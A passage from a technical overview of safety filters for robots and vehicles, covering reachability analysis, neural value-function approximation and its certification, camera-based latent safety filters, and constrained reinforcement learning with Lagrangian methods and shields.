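Bansal and colleagues distinguish the backward reachable tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure exactly at the end of the horizon. If two aircraft will inevitably pass too close after 30 seconds but be well apart after 60, their state is in the 60-second tube but may not be in the 60-second set. Safety analysis usually requires the tube because it includes states that lead to failure at any time within the horizon.

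### Working backward one step at a time

If time advances in steps, V satisfies an equation that Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, call the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min( l(s), max over actions of V(next state) )

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. The corresponding equation in ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later rewards can make up for a crash. Here, a crash makes the minimum negative, and later margins can't raise it.

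A computer can solve the equation by setting V equal to the margin everywhere and then applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose the car is going 16 m/s and each step lasts one second. Under full braking, it covers 12 meters in the first second and 4 in the next, then stands still. The table shows the values for two starting distances.

| Distance to wall | Margin | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
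|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 m | 14 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Each pass extends the horizon by one second. The car at 14 meters still looks safe after one pass, but the second shows that it will crash. After that the values stop changing and match the formula d − v²/(2a).

### A game against the worst disturbance

As the time steps shrink toward zero, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Its version with disturbances also bears the name of Rufus Isaacs, who studied games played in continuous time. With u for the action, w for the disturbance and f for the model of the motion, it is

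min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w), l(x) − V } = 0

V equals the margin l at the end of the horizon, and the computer solves the equation backward in time from there. The equation implies that V never exceeds the current margin. Where V is below the current margin, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant as long as the controller and the disturbance both play optimally.

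The car's value function passes this test, since full braking keeps V constant and any weaker braking makes it fall.

The max and min turn the problem into a game in which the controller maximizes the margin and the disturbance minimizes it. Bansal and colleagues explain that the disturbance has an advantage, because its action can depend on the controller's current action. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever the pilot does, even though wind doesn't respond to a pilot in this way.

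To account for the slope or tailwind from the previous section, the designer only has to specify a bound of 1 m/s² on the disturbance, instead of rebuilding the barrier by hand. The solution of the game is then V = d − v²/14.

### The least-restrictive filter

V defines a safety filter. While V is positive, the filter allows every proposed action. When V reaches zero, the filter switches to the action that maximizes V, which for the car is full braking. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it intervenes only at the edge of the largest safe set. It is the perfect filter from the first section if V and the model are exact.

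A computed V has numerical errors, so in practice the filter intervenes when V falls to a small positive number ε. This works because the system can also stay forever in the set where V ≥ ε. Wabersich and colleagues used ε = 0.02 for a simulated pendulum with a weak motor and limits on its angle and speed. Computing V on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The resulting safe set contained the one from their hand-built barrier, so the pendulum had more room to move.

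If V is differentiable, it is also a control barrier function. Everywhere in the safe set, some action keeps V from falling, and the barrier condition is weaker, since it lets V fall at a rate of up to αV. A designer can therefore use V in the barrier filter, which starts to correct actions earlier and more gently. But V often has kinks, typically where two escapes are equally good, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) mentions a standard two-vehicle test problem in which the tube's surface has such kinks.

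Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter in a study of 83 people driving in a realistic racing simulator. They used a neural network to approximate the value function. Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the barrier-style filter than with the one that took over at the last moment, and the barrier-style filter was at least as robust.

### When the model is wrong

The unsafe region is computed from the model, so an error in the model moves the boundary. Suppose the road is even wetter than in the previous section and the car can brake at only a = 4 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 50 meters to stop. At 35 meters from the wall, the dry-road value function gives a safety margin of 10 meters, but the car actually needs 15 meters more than it has. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car hits the wall about 2.3 seconds later at 11 m/s.

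The least-restrictive filter makes this worse because it brakes only when V reaches zero, at 25 meters rather than 35. The car then hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. A barrier filter with α = 1 would start braking at 45 meters, which is also too late.

The buffer ε is a poor remedy because it is fixed, while the extra distance the car needs on the wet road grows with speed. That distance is v²/16, which is 25 meters at 20 m/s and 56 meters at 30 m/s. A buffer large enough for 30 m/s would be far too cautious at 20 m/s.

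A better remedy is to include the wet road in the disturbance. If the designer lets the disturbance reduce braking by up to 4 m/s², the solution is V = d − v²/8, which is correct on the wet road. On a dry road, the filter intervenes at twice the necessary distance. If the designer allowed a reduction of 8 m/s², the car's full braking power, no moving car would count as safe. The designer therefore needs a bound that holds but is not much larger than necessary, as with the norm bound in safe Bayesian optimization.

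Driving data can reveal the error. Under the dry-road model, V stays constant during full braking, but on the wet road it falls at 10 meters per second when the car is traveling at 20 m/s. A program that compares the predicted and measured changes in V could detect the error as soon as the car brakes hard, but that is too late if the car first brakes hard at the edge of the supposed safe set.

### The cost of a grid

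Few systems have a formula for V like the car's. For most, the computer lays a grid over the state space and stores the value of V at each point. With 100 points per axis, a system with three state variables needs 10⁶ points, which take up about 8 megabytes. Six variables need 10¹² points and 8 terabytes, and the 12 variables of a drone need 10²⁴ points. The computer must also update every point many times. If this took a minute for 10⁶ points, it would take nearly two years for 10¹².

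The grid in safe Bayesian optimization also grows exponentially, but with the number of adjustable settings rather than the number of state variables. Unlike that method, reachability analysis needs no trials on the real machine, but it does need computing time before the system starts. Once the computer has stored V, the filter only has to look up its value and slope.

Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit for using grids directly at about five state variables. They add that attempts with seven had to use very coarse grids, on which numerical errors quickly built up. Faster computers have not changed the exponential growth, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives it as the reason the classical method handles only low-dimensional systems.

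Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, timed a standard grid solver on a pursuit game with four state variables. The solver took 2.4 seconds with 15 points per axis and 197 seconds with 35. The number of cells grew about 30-fold, but the time grew about 80-fold because a finer grid usually also requires shorter time steps. They also point out that the grid has to cover the whole tube, so the user must know roughly where the tube lies before computing it.

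### Splitting a system into parts

If a system consists of parts that hardly affect each other, the computer can analyze each part on its own grid and combine the results. Two grids with three variables each have 2 million cells in total, compared with 10¹² for a single grid with six variables.

This can fail when the parts share an action, much as two barriers can conflict. Suppose one grid covers the wall and another covers the truck that followed the car in the previous section. At 25 meters and 20 m/s, each grid marks the state safe, but avoiding the wall requires full braking and avoiding the truck requires gentle braking. Wetzlinger and Althoff report that early decomposition methods gave no rigorous results for such conflicts, but that later work addressed the problem.

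### Moving whole shapes instead of grid points

Set-propagation methods don't use a grid. They describe a whole region of states by a simple shape and calculate how that shape moves. A common choice is the zonotope, which has a center c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 }

In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon. A box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, but as a zonotope it needs only 100 generators, or about 10,000 numbers. Two operations take especially little computation. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the computer multiplies the center and each generator by the matrix. To add the effects of two independent influences, it adds the centers and joins the lists of generators. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation required by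 many set-propagation methods grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

These operations are enough for linear systems, whose motion has the form ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ew with constant matrices A, B and E. In such a system the effects of the starting state, the action and the disturbance simply add up. Wetzlinger and Althoff use this to compute the states that cannot avoid being in the failure set F at a given time t:

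1. Enlarge F by everything the disturbance can do in time t.
2. Shrink the result by everything the controller can do in time t.
3. Move the result backward in time by multiplying it by the matrix e^(−At).

For example, suppose a boat must stay out of a zone that extends 10 meters to either side of a buoy. In one second the current can move the boat up to 2 meters and its engine can move it up to 5. The first step accounts for the current by extending the zone to 12 meters on each side, and the second accounts for the engine by shrinking it to 7. The third changes nothing, because the boat does not drift on its own in this model. A boat within 7 meters of the buoy is not guaranteed to be outside the zone one second later.

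A boat 8 meters from the buoy is already in the zone, but the result leaves it out because it could be clear after a second. To find the tube, the method has to cover every moment up to the horizon, which is harder. A state is in the tube only if every possible sequence of actions can fail, so Wetzlinger and Althoff choose a limited number of action sequences, compute the states from which each one can fail, and keep the states common to all these regions. Checking more sequences could only remove states, so the computed region always contains the true tube. The method may reject some safe states, but it never certifies an unsafe one as long as the model and the disturbance bounds are correct.

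On the pursuit game, this took 0.11 seconds and gave a result similar to the grid's. The researchers then tested a line of trucks with three state variables per truck, treating the leading truck's acceleration as the disturbance. The method computed the tube for 33 trucks, or 99 variables, in 70 seconds, but did not finish within 100 seconds for 50 trucks. It handled 667 trucks when it only had to consider failure at a single moment.

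Other set-propagation methods work forward from all possible initial states. They calculate a region containing every state the system can reach and check whether it touches the failure set. In *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) speed this up by taking large time steps while the region is far from the failure set. If a step produces a region that touches the failure set, the program goes back and tries a step half as long. On a heat-flow model with 200 variables, it needed 28 steps, compared with 20,000 for a method with fixed steps.

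The forward check treats all inputs as uncertain, so it can show that a system with a given controller is safe, but it doesn't find an action that would prevent failure. A failed check is also inconclusive, because the calculated region is larger than the true one and may include failure states the system can never reach.

The largest example is in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018). They modeled heat spreading through a block divided into 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, with one state variable per point. Only the initial temperature of a heated corner region was uncertain, and they checked only the temperature at the center. Each point exchanges heat only with its neighbors, so nearly all the entries in the matrix A are zero. The method depends on this structure and would fail if all billion variables were uncertain and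 affected one another.

| Method | State variables | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 35 points per axis | 4 | 197 seconds | Cost grows exponentially |
| Backward, whole time interval (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | 99 | 70 seconds | Linear systems; may reject safe states |
| Backward, single moment (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | 2,001 | 84 seconds | Linear systems; ignores earlier failures |
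| Forward (Bjørn and colleagues) | 578 | 2.6 seconds | Linear systems; does not choose actions |
| Forward (Bak and colleagues) | 1 billion | More than 13 hours | Linear systems with few uncertain quantities; checks separate moments only |

Most robots and vehicles are nonlinear, but engineers can approximate their motion with a linear model and treat the error as an extra disturbance. The result then also depends on the assumed bound on that error being correct. Wetzlinger and Althoff used this approach, with six state variables, for a drone that must not hit the ground. When they made the disturbance in the drone's horizontal motion ten times larger, the region of unavoidable failure grew. Bansal and Tomlin warn that linearizing can make the result overly conservative. For strongly nonlinear systems with many variables, researchers therefore often train a neural network to approximate V,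 but Wetzlinger and Althoff note that this gives up the safety guarantee.

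## Reachability with neural networks and what can still be certified

A neural network can replace the grid that limits reachability analysis to about five state variables. The network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the safety value V. It needs a few megabytes of memory whether the state has three variables or twelve. Training it is difficult because nobody has the correct values of V for a large system, so researchers instead train it to satisfy one of the two equations that define V.

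### Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, uses the continuous-time equation. In each training step it draws about 65,000 random states and times and minimizes a loss with two parts:

|V(x, T) − l(x)| + λ · |min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V·f, l(x) − V }|

The second part measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. If the network returned the braking car's distance to the wall, the loss at 20 m/s would be 20, because that distance shrinks by 20 meters per second whatever the driver does at that instant. For the correct function, d − v²/(2a), the loss is zero. The first part of the loss applies only at the end of the horizon, where V must equal the margin l. Without it, the network could satisfy the equation with a useless answer, such as −100 everywhere.

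Training starts at the end of the horizon and gradually adds earlier times. The network uses sine activations because the loss depends on its slopes, which the more common ReLU activations represent poorly. With ReLU, the error was about ten times as large even in three dimensions.

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours | 0.43% of the volume misclassified |
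| The same two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours | Similar mean squared error |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours | None |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 25 hours | None |

The six-variable problem is the three-variable one in different coordinates, and its solution is no more complicated, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The nine-variable problem is new and includes states in which a pursuer can force two other vehicles to collide with each other, which analyzing each pair of vehicles separately would miss. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that many robots' value functions have a simple structure that a network can exploit.

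Errors measured later in nine dimensions were much larger than 0.43%. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, trained nine versions of the network on a three-vehicle problem and simulated 100,000 random states for each. The simulated outcome differed from the network's prediction for between 18.4% and 27.6% of the states. These figures include safe states marked unsafe, which are harmless errors, and training took about two hours instead of 20. Even with these caveats, the result suggests that a small error in three dimensions is weak evidence of a small error in nine.

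### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced the other approach in 2019. It uses reinforcement learning and needs only examples of what happens after each action, so a simulator can replace the formula for the motion. The step-by-step safety Bellman equation has a flaw for this purpose, because V = −100 everywhere satisfies it too, and an update that starts there never leaves. The remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

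V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min( l(s), max over actions of V(next state) )

Updating two different guesses for V multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, because the term (1 − γ)·l(s) is the same for both and taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase that difference. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single function from any starting guess, as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) note for bounded margins and dynamics in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. This convergence holds for exact updates, which a neural network only approximates.

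The discount also changes the computed value. A car 14 meters from the wall at 16 m/s has margins of 14, 2 and −2 at one-second intervals under full braking, so it will crash and its true value is −2. With γ = 0.8, the value after one second is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2, and the value at the start is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × (−1.2) = 1.84. A filter using this function would classify the car as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start is −1.80, close to the true value, but cutting an initial error to a hundredth takes up to 459 updates, compared with 21 for γ = 0.8.

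Nakamura and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the exact answer. The learned function wrongly marked 1.1% of states as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 starting states where the exact controller avoids it.

### Correcting the learned value

Both approaches produce a network with errors in unknown places. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses the fact that the network also defines a controller, which always picks the action that raises V fastest. If the network marks a state as safe, its controller should be able to avoid failure from there, and a simulation can check this.

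The correction, δ, is the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Suppose the network gives a value of 1 to a car moving at 20 m/s that has 23 meters to stop but needs 25. The simulated car crashes, so δ is at least 1. If the designer certifies only states with a learned value above δ, every certified state is safe by definition.

Finding δ exactly would require checking every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it by scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on random ones. The program draws N states uniformly from those currently considered safe and simulates each. If any fail, it raises δ to the highest learned value among them and draws a new batch. It stops when a whole batch passes, usually after three or four rounds. The batch size must satisfy

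N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

The unsafe share of the certified set is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − β. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 simulations per batch. This is only about five times as many as the roughly 15,800 required for β = 0.001.

They applied this to three cars avoiding each other, a system with nine state variables. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. About five of a million states from the remainder failed in a separate check. Their theorem covers only systems without disturbances, so it would not apply if wind could push the cars.

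The same correction applies everywhere, so one badly learned region shrinks the safe set in all the others. Lin and Bansal demonstrated this with a three-variable network that they deliberately trained for too short a time. Its worst errors occurred near one heading, but the correction removed safe states at every heading. Dividing the states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered a safe set 35% larger.

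### How much an unsafe share of ε can hide

In high dimensions, a guarantee that at most one state in 1,000 is unsafe is much weaker than a guarantee that none is, because a tiny share of the volume can span a large part of every variable's range. In a certified set shaped like a nine-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that spans 46% of every range fills only 0.09% of the volume, since 0.46⁹ is about 0.0009. Every state in that smaller cube could lead to a collision without contradicting the guarantee. Even an unsafe share of five in a million is enough to include a cube that spans a quarter of every range.

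The share also refers to states drawn uniformly at random, but a machine does not encounter states uniformly. If the usual route to work passes through the smaller cube on one trip in ten, the cars crash on 10% of trips even though the bound of 0.1% is correct. A safety filter makes this mismatch likely, because the system may spend much of its time near the boundary, where a small error in V can make an unsafe state look safe.

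Running more simulations reduces ε, but no finite number brings it to zero. An ε of one in a million requires about 76 million simulations per batch.

### Allowing some failures in the sample

The 2022 method certifies a set only if a whole batch passes, so a few stray errors can force it to discard a large region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead count the failures. If k of N sampled states fail, then with probability at least 1 − β the unsafe share is at most any ε for which

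Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true unsafe share were exactly ε. In one nine-variable test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

A designer can now get a larger certified set by accepting a weaker safety guarantee. On the three-car problem, lowering the certified safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81. The permitted unsafe share rose from 1 state in 100,000 to 26. Whether that is acceptable depends on where those states are, which the method does not identify.

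Lin and Bansal derived the same bound from conformal prediction by treating each simulated run's smallest margin as a score to calibrate. They also proved more generally that the standard form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization, so switching between the two does not strengthen the guarantee.

Retraining on the simulated outcomes can help more. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding forbidden zones, the original network yielded no set that was at least 99.99% safe. After retraining, the certified set had a volume of 0.19.

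### Bounding the error at every state

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a bound that holds everywhere in a chosen region. They start from DeepReach's loss. If the network differs from the correct margin by at most ε₁ at the end of the horizon, and violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by at most ε₂ at every state and time, then its value is wrong by at most

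ε₁ + ε₂·(T − t)

where T − t is the time remaining. For a car with a 2.5-second horizon, an ε₁ of 0.1 meters and an ε₂ of 0.5 meters per second would limit the error to 1.35 meters. Every state with a learned value above 1.35 would then be safe over that horizon, including states that no random sample is likely to contain.

As with neural barriers, a low training loss doesn't establish ε₁ and ε₂. Solanki and colleagues therefore check both with the SMT solver dReal and retrain the network near any violation it finds.

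The worked example from Solanki and colleagues has two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with 16 neurons. The solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It refuted a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, but proved it after retraining. It then proved 0.243 in 92 minutes, but further training could not reach 0.219. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of network they can check, and DeepReach's networks have three layers of 512 neurons.

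### Checking small regions during flight

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and certifies a large system loosely. In its simulated race, a drone must overtake an opponent before a gate without entering the air the opponent pushes downward. The two drones have 12 state variables in total, and the opponent follows a known controller.

Before the race, the program samples 158 pairs of nearby starting states, simulates each pair with the same actions, and records how far apart the two states drift. It uses this drift and a slope limit to lower its estimate of the safety margin, and certifies the states where the estimate remains positive. If the drone leaves the certified region during the race, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary. It simulates 158 states from the ball, shrinks the ball to exclude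 any failures, and repeats until a batch has none. If the drone is outside both the certified region and the ball, it relies on a conventional planner to bring it back, without a guarantee.

The small sample allows only ε = 0.1 with 99.9% confidence, so up to 10% of states in the ball, for example, may still lead to failure. Smith and colleagues state that these bounds apply to the states they sample for verification, not those the drone encounters while racing. They use the certificates mainly to decide when to trust the learned controller. Across 500 simulated starts, their system won safely more often than the alternatives they tested. It is not yet fast enough, because the drone needs a decision every 100 milliseconds and the average one took 126 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer.

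| Method | State variables | What was checked | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal, 2022 | 9 | 75,683 uniformly drawn states per batch | At most 0.1% of the certified set is unsafe |
| Lin and Bansal, 2023 | 9 | 3.7 million uniformly drawn states, 731 failures | At most 0.021% of the set is unsafe, with 90% confidence |
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 | Every state and time in the region | The value is within 0.243 of the truth everywhere |
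| Smith and colleagues | 12 | 158 pairs before the race, 158 states per ball during it | At most 10% errors under each sampling distribution |

All four methods also assume that the simulator or the equations of motion are correct.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

For some failures, nobody can write down the margin or the equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A camera shows when candy is on the table, but a formula for the spill would have to describe the bag, the gripper and every piece of candy.

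Some reachability methods replace the equations of motion with a world model, a network trained on recorded images and actions. It encodes each image as a latent vector and predicts the next vector for any proposed action. People label the recorded images that show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels provides the safety margin. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation using only the model's predictions, so this stage causes no real failures.

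The robot arm still had to spill candy beforehand, in 150 demonstrations among the 1,300 recordings for the Skittles task. The method therefore suits failures that are acceptable to cause on purpose.

On the three-variable car problem, the image-based filter did nearly as well as the one given the car's true position. It wrongly marked 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, and kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting states.

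A harder simulated task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the learned value function predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had already fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the robot lifted its block in the remaining 80%. With a competing filter that estimates the risk of failure, blocks fell in 22% of runs at the strictest setting, but the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

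On the real arm, the researchers tested a controller trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but candy still fell out in 26.4% of the 15 filtered runs. In all but one of those spills, the arm lost less than 5% of the candy, whereas the unfiltered controller often spilled about 85%. The filter did not hinder a better controller that rarely spilled.

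Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The bound that Lutkus and colleagues derived for latent barriers shows that a guarantee would need a limit on the model's largest prediction error, and nobody has such a limit for a model that uses about 98,000 numbers to represent a bag of candy.

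### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter marked states unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the more dangerous case in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their world model's training data had no examples of a car entering one of the two forbidden zones. The model predicted that a car entering that zone would jump out to a safe place, so a filter trained on these predictions would let the car drive in.

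Their remedy adds a structural prior, the belief that unfamiliar situations are dangerous. They train several networks to predict the next latent vector and measure how much the networks disagree, beyond the randomness that each one expects. If u is this disagreement and ε is now a threshold for it, the new margin is

min( l(z), κ·(ε − u) )

where z is the latent vector and κ is a positive scaling constant. A state counts as a failure if the classifier recognizes one or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from both, and also from states that would inevitably lead to either. Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real arm, including one that a person operated remotely to play Jenga, where most of the ways a tower can fall are missing from the training data. They report that it prevented failures despite the limited data.

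Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold, but the resulting guarantee only limits false alarms. With an error level of 5%, the filter recognizes at least 95% of familiar transitions as familiar. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions also pass as familiar, because there are no examples of those to calibrate with. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is small and the filter misses the hazard.

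### Specifying the constraint with a picture or a sentence

The filters described so far need retraining whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a filter that lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying an image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, and the failure set contains the latent vectors whose similarity to it exceeds a calibrated threshold.

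*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) expresses constraints as sentences such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model encodes the sentence together with the camera images and the arm's position, and one value function covers all the constraints. The paper tests the method on 50 simulated scenes per task, with a controller that ignores the constraint.

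| Task and filter | Collisions with a forbidden object | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block, camera-based filter | 46% | 40% |
| Moving a block, filter given exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Wiping a table, no filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping a table, camera-based filter | 72% | 6% |
| Wiping a table, filter given exact positions | 48% | 9% |

For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed. With the camera-based filter, the robot removed almost no dirt, yet its arm still hit a forbidden object in 72% of scenes. Poor vision explains only some of these collisions, because the filter with exact positions also allowed many.

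The filter responds to the sentence. When the controller steered the arm straight at an object, the arm touched it in 74% of block-moving scenes if the object was allowed and in 26% if it was forbidden. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52% in the block-moving task and from 38% to 56% in the wiping task. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the constraint.

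Training such a filter also requires a way to decide which states violate a sentence. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the violations, and four models detected fewer than 2%. The researchers therefore trained their filters with exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

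## Training a policy under safety constraints

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A safety filter corrects the policy from outside, but researchers also try to make the policy itself safe by training it under a constraint. Most state that constraint as a limit on average cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes later steps count less, the task is to find the policy that

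maximizes E[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, for a reward of 10 and no cost, or cut through a hazard, for a reward of 14 and a cost of 50. If the limit on average cost is 25, the best policy cuts through the hazard on a random half of its trips. Its average reward is 12 and its average cost is 25, but each trip through the hazard has a cost of twice the limit.

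### Why Lagrangian methods break the limit first

A Lagrangian method puts a price λ on cost and trains the policy to maximize reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of episodes, it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured average cost − d))

The multiplier λ usually starts at or near zero and rises only when the measured cost exceeds the limit. With η = 0.001, the delivery robot at first cuts through the hazard on every trip, so λ rises by 0.025 per batch. The long route becomes the better choice only when λ exceeds 0.08, which takes four batches, or 400 hazard crossings if a batch has 100 trips. The robot then takes the long route for one batch, its cost falls below the limit, λ drops to 0.075, and the robot goes back to the hazard.

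Starting with a high penalty weight would not solve the problem, because the weight multiplies an estimate of cost, and an agent without prior knowledge has no basis for predicting a cost in a place it has never visited. Guerrier and colleagues call such constraints soft because these methods encourage safe behavior without overriding the agent's actions during exploration.

### Violations measured during training

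Researchers often test these methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots navigate around hazards or run below a speed limit. The robots incur costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and speeding (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster benchmark with harder versions of some of these tasks and several new ones. Each training run lasts 500 million steps, or about 87 days of continuous movement for the simulated humanoid.

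With a cost limit of 25 per episode, the standard Lagrangian method finished training within the limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty. In a task where a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked also finished within the cost limit, but three of them broke it during training. One of the three, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 on average over the whole of training. In two navigation tasks every method had noticeable violations, because the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them". A variant of the Lagrangian method that adjusts the multiplier λ more smoothly overshot the limit less than the standard method.

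Other recent results are similar. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian method had the most violations of the methods compared on a one-legged hopping robot. *RECREG* (2026) also found that a Lagrangian method had difficulty reducing violations, probably because its penalties fluctuated. Even the newer method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) has a higher violation rate at first on two navigation tasks, though the rate then falls quickly.

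Policies can also violate safety constraints after training. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), policies trained with a Lagrangian method on a simulated car exceeded the cost limit in 20.8% of 1,200 test episodes. In 13.2% of episodes, the cost was more than four times the limit.

### Blocking actions during training

One way to add prior knowledge is to filter the policy's actions while it learns. When the actions form a short list, researchers usually call the filter a shield. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines it as a function that labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. If a policy would choose three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If the shield blocks all three, a default policy takes over.

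In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program computes the shield before training, using a model of the environment and a chosen risk threshold. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Shielded agents had few violations, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the best policy trained with a perfect safety filter performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on after training. Many researchers have assumed that filtering limits how good a policy can become. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter executes a safe action whatever the policy proposes, so training that starts in the safe set never causes a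 failure. It also leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available and earns the same reward as before.

They tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. The first simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can then come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final policies matched or beat those trained without it. The second filter uses a neural estimate of the safety value and let some violations through, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The first filter's perfect record depends on an accurate simulator and on the fact that a stopped car stays safe. It also covers only the training of the task policy, not the earlier reinforcement learning of the fallback policy. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for systems with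 many state variables, likewise notes that its proof for a perfect filter does not cover the learned one.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

In the earlier example, a car is 35 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s, and the barrier filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². Whether the policy proposes to accelerate, coast or brake gently, the filter brakes at 4 m/s². All three proposals have the same result, so the policy gets no signal that one is worse than another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

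The learning program also has to decide which action to credit with the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, recommends crediting the executed action, because the car never carried out the proposed one. The program then learns about braking at 4 m/s² but nothing about accelerating. If it credits the proposed action instead, it learns that accelerating toward a wall is harmless, which is true only while the filter is on.

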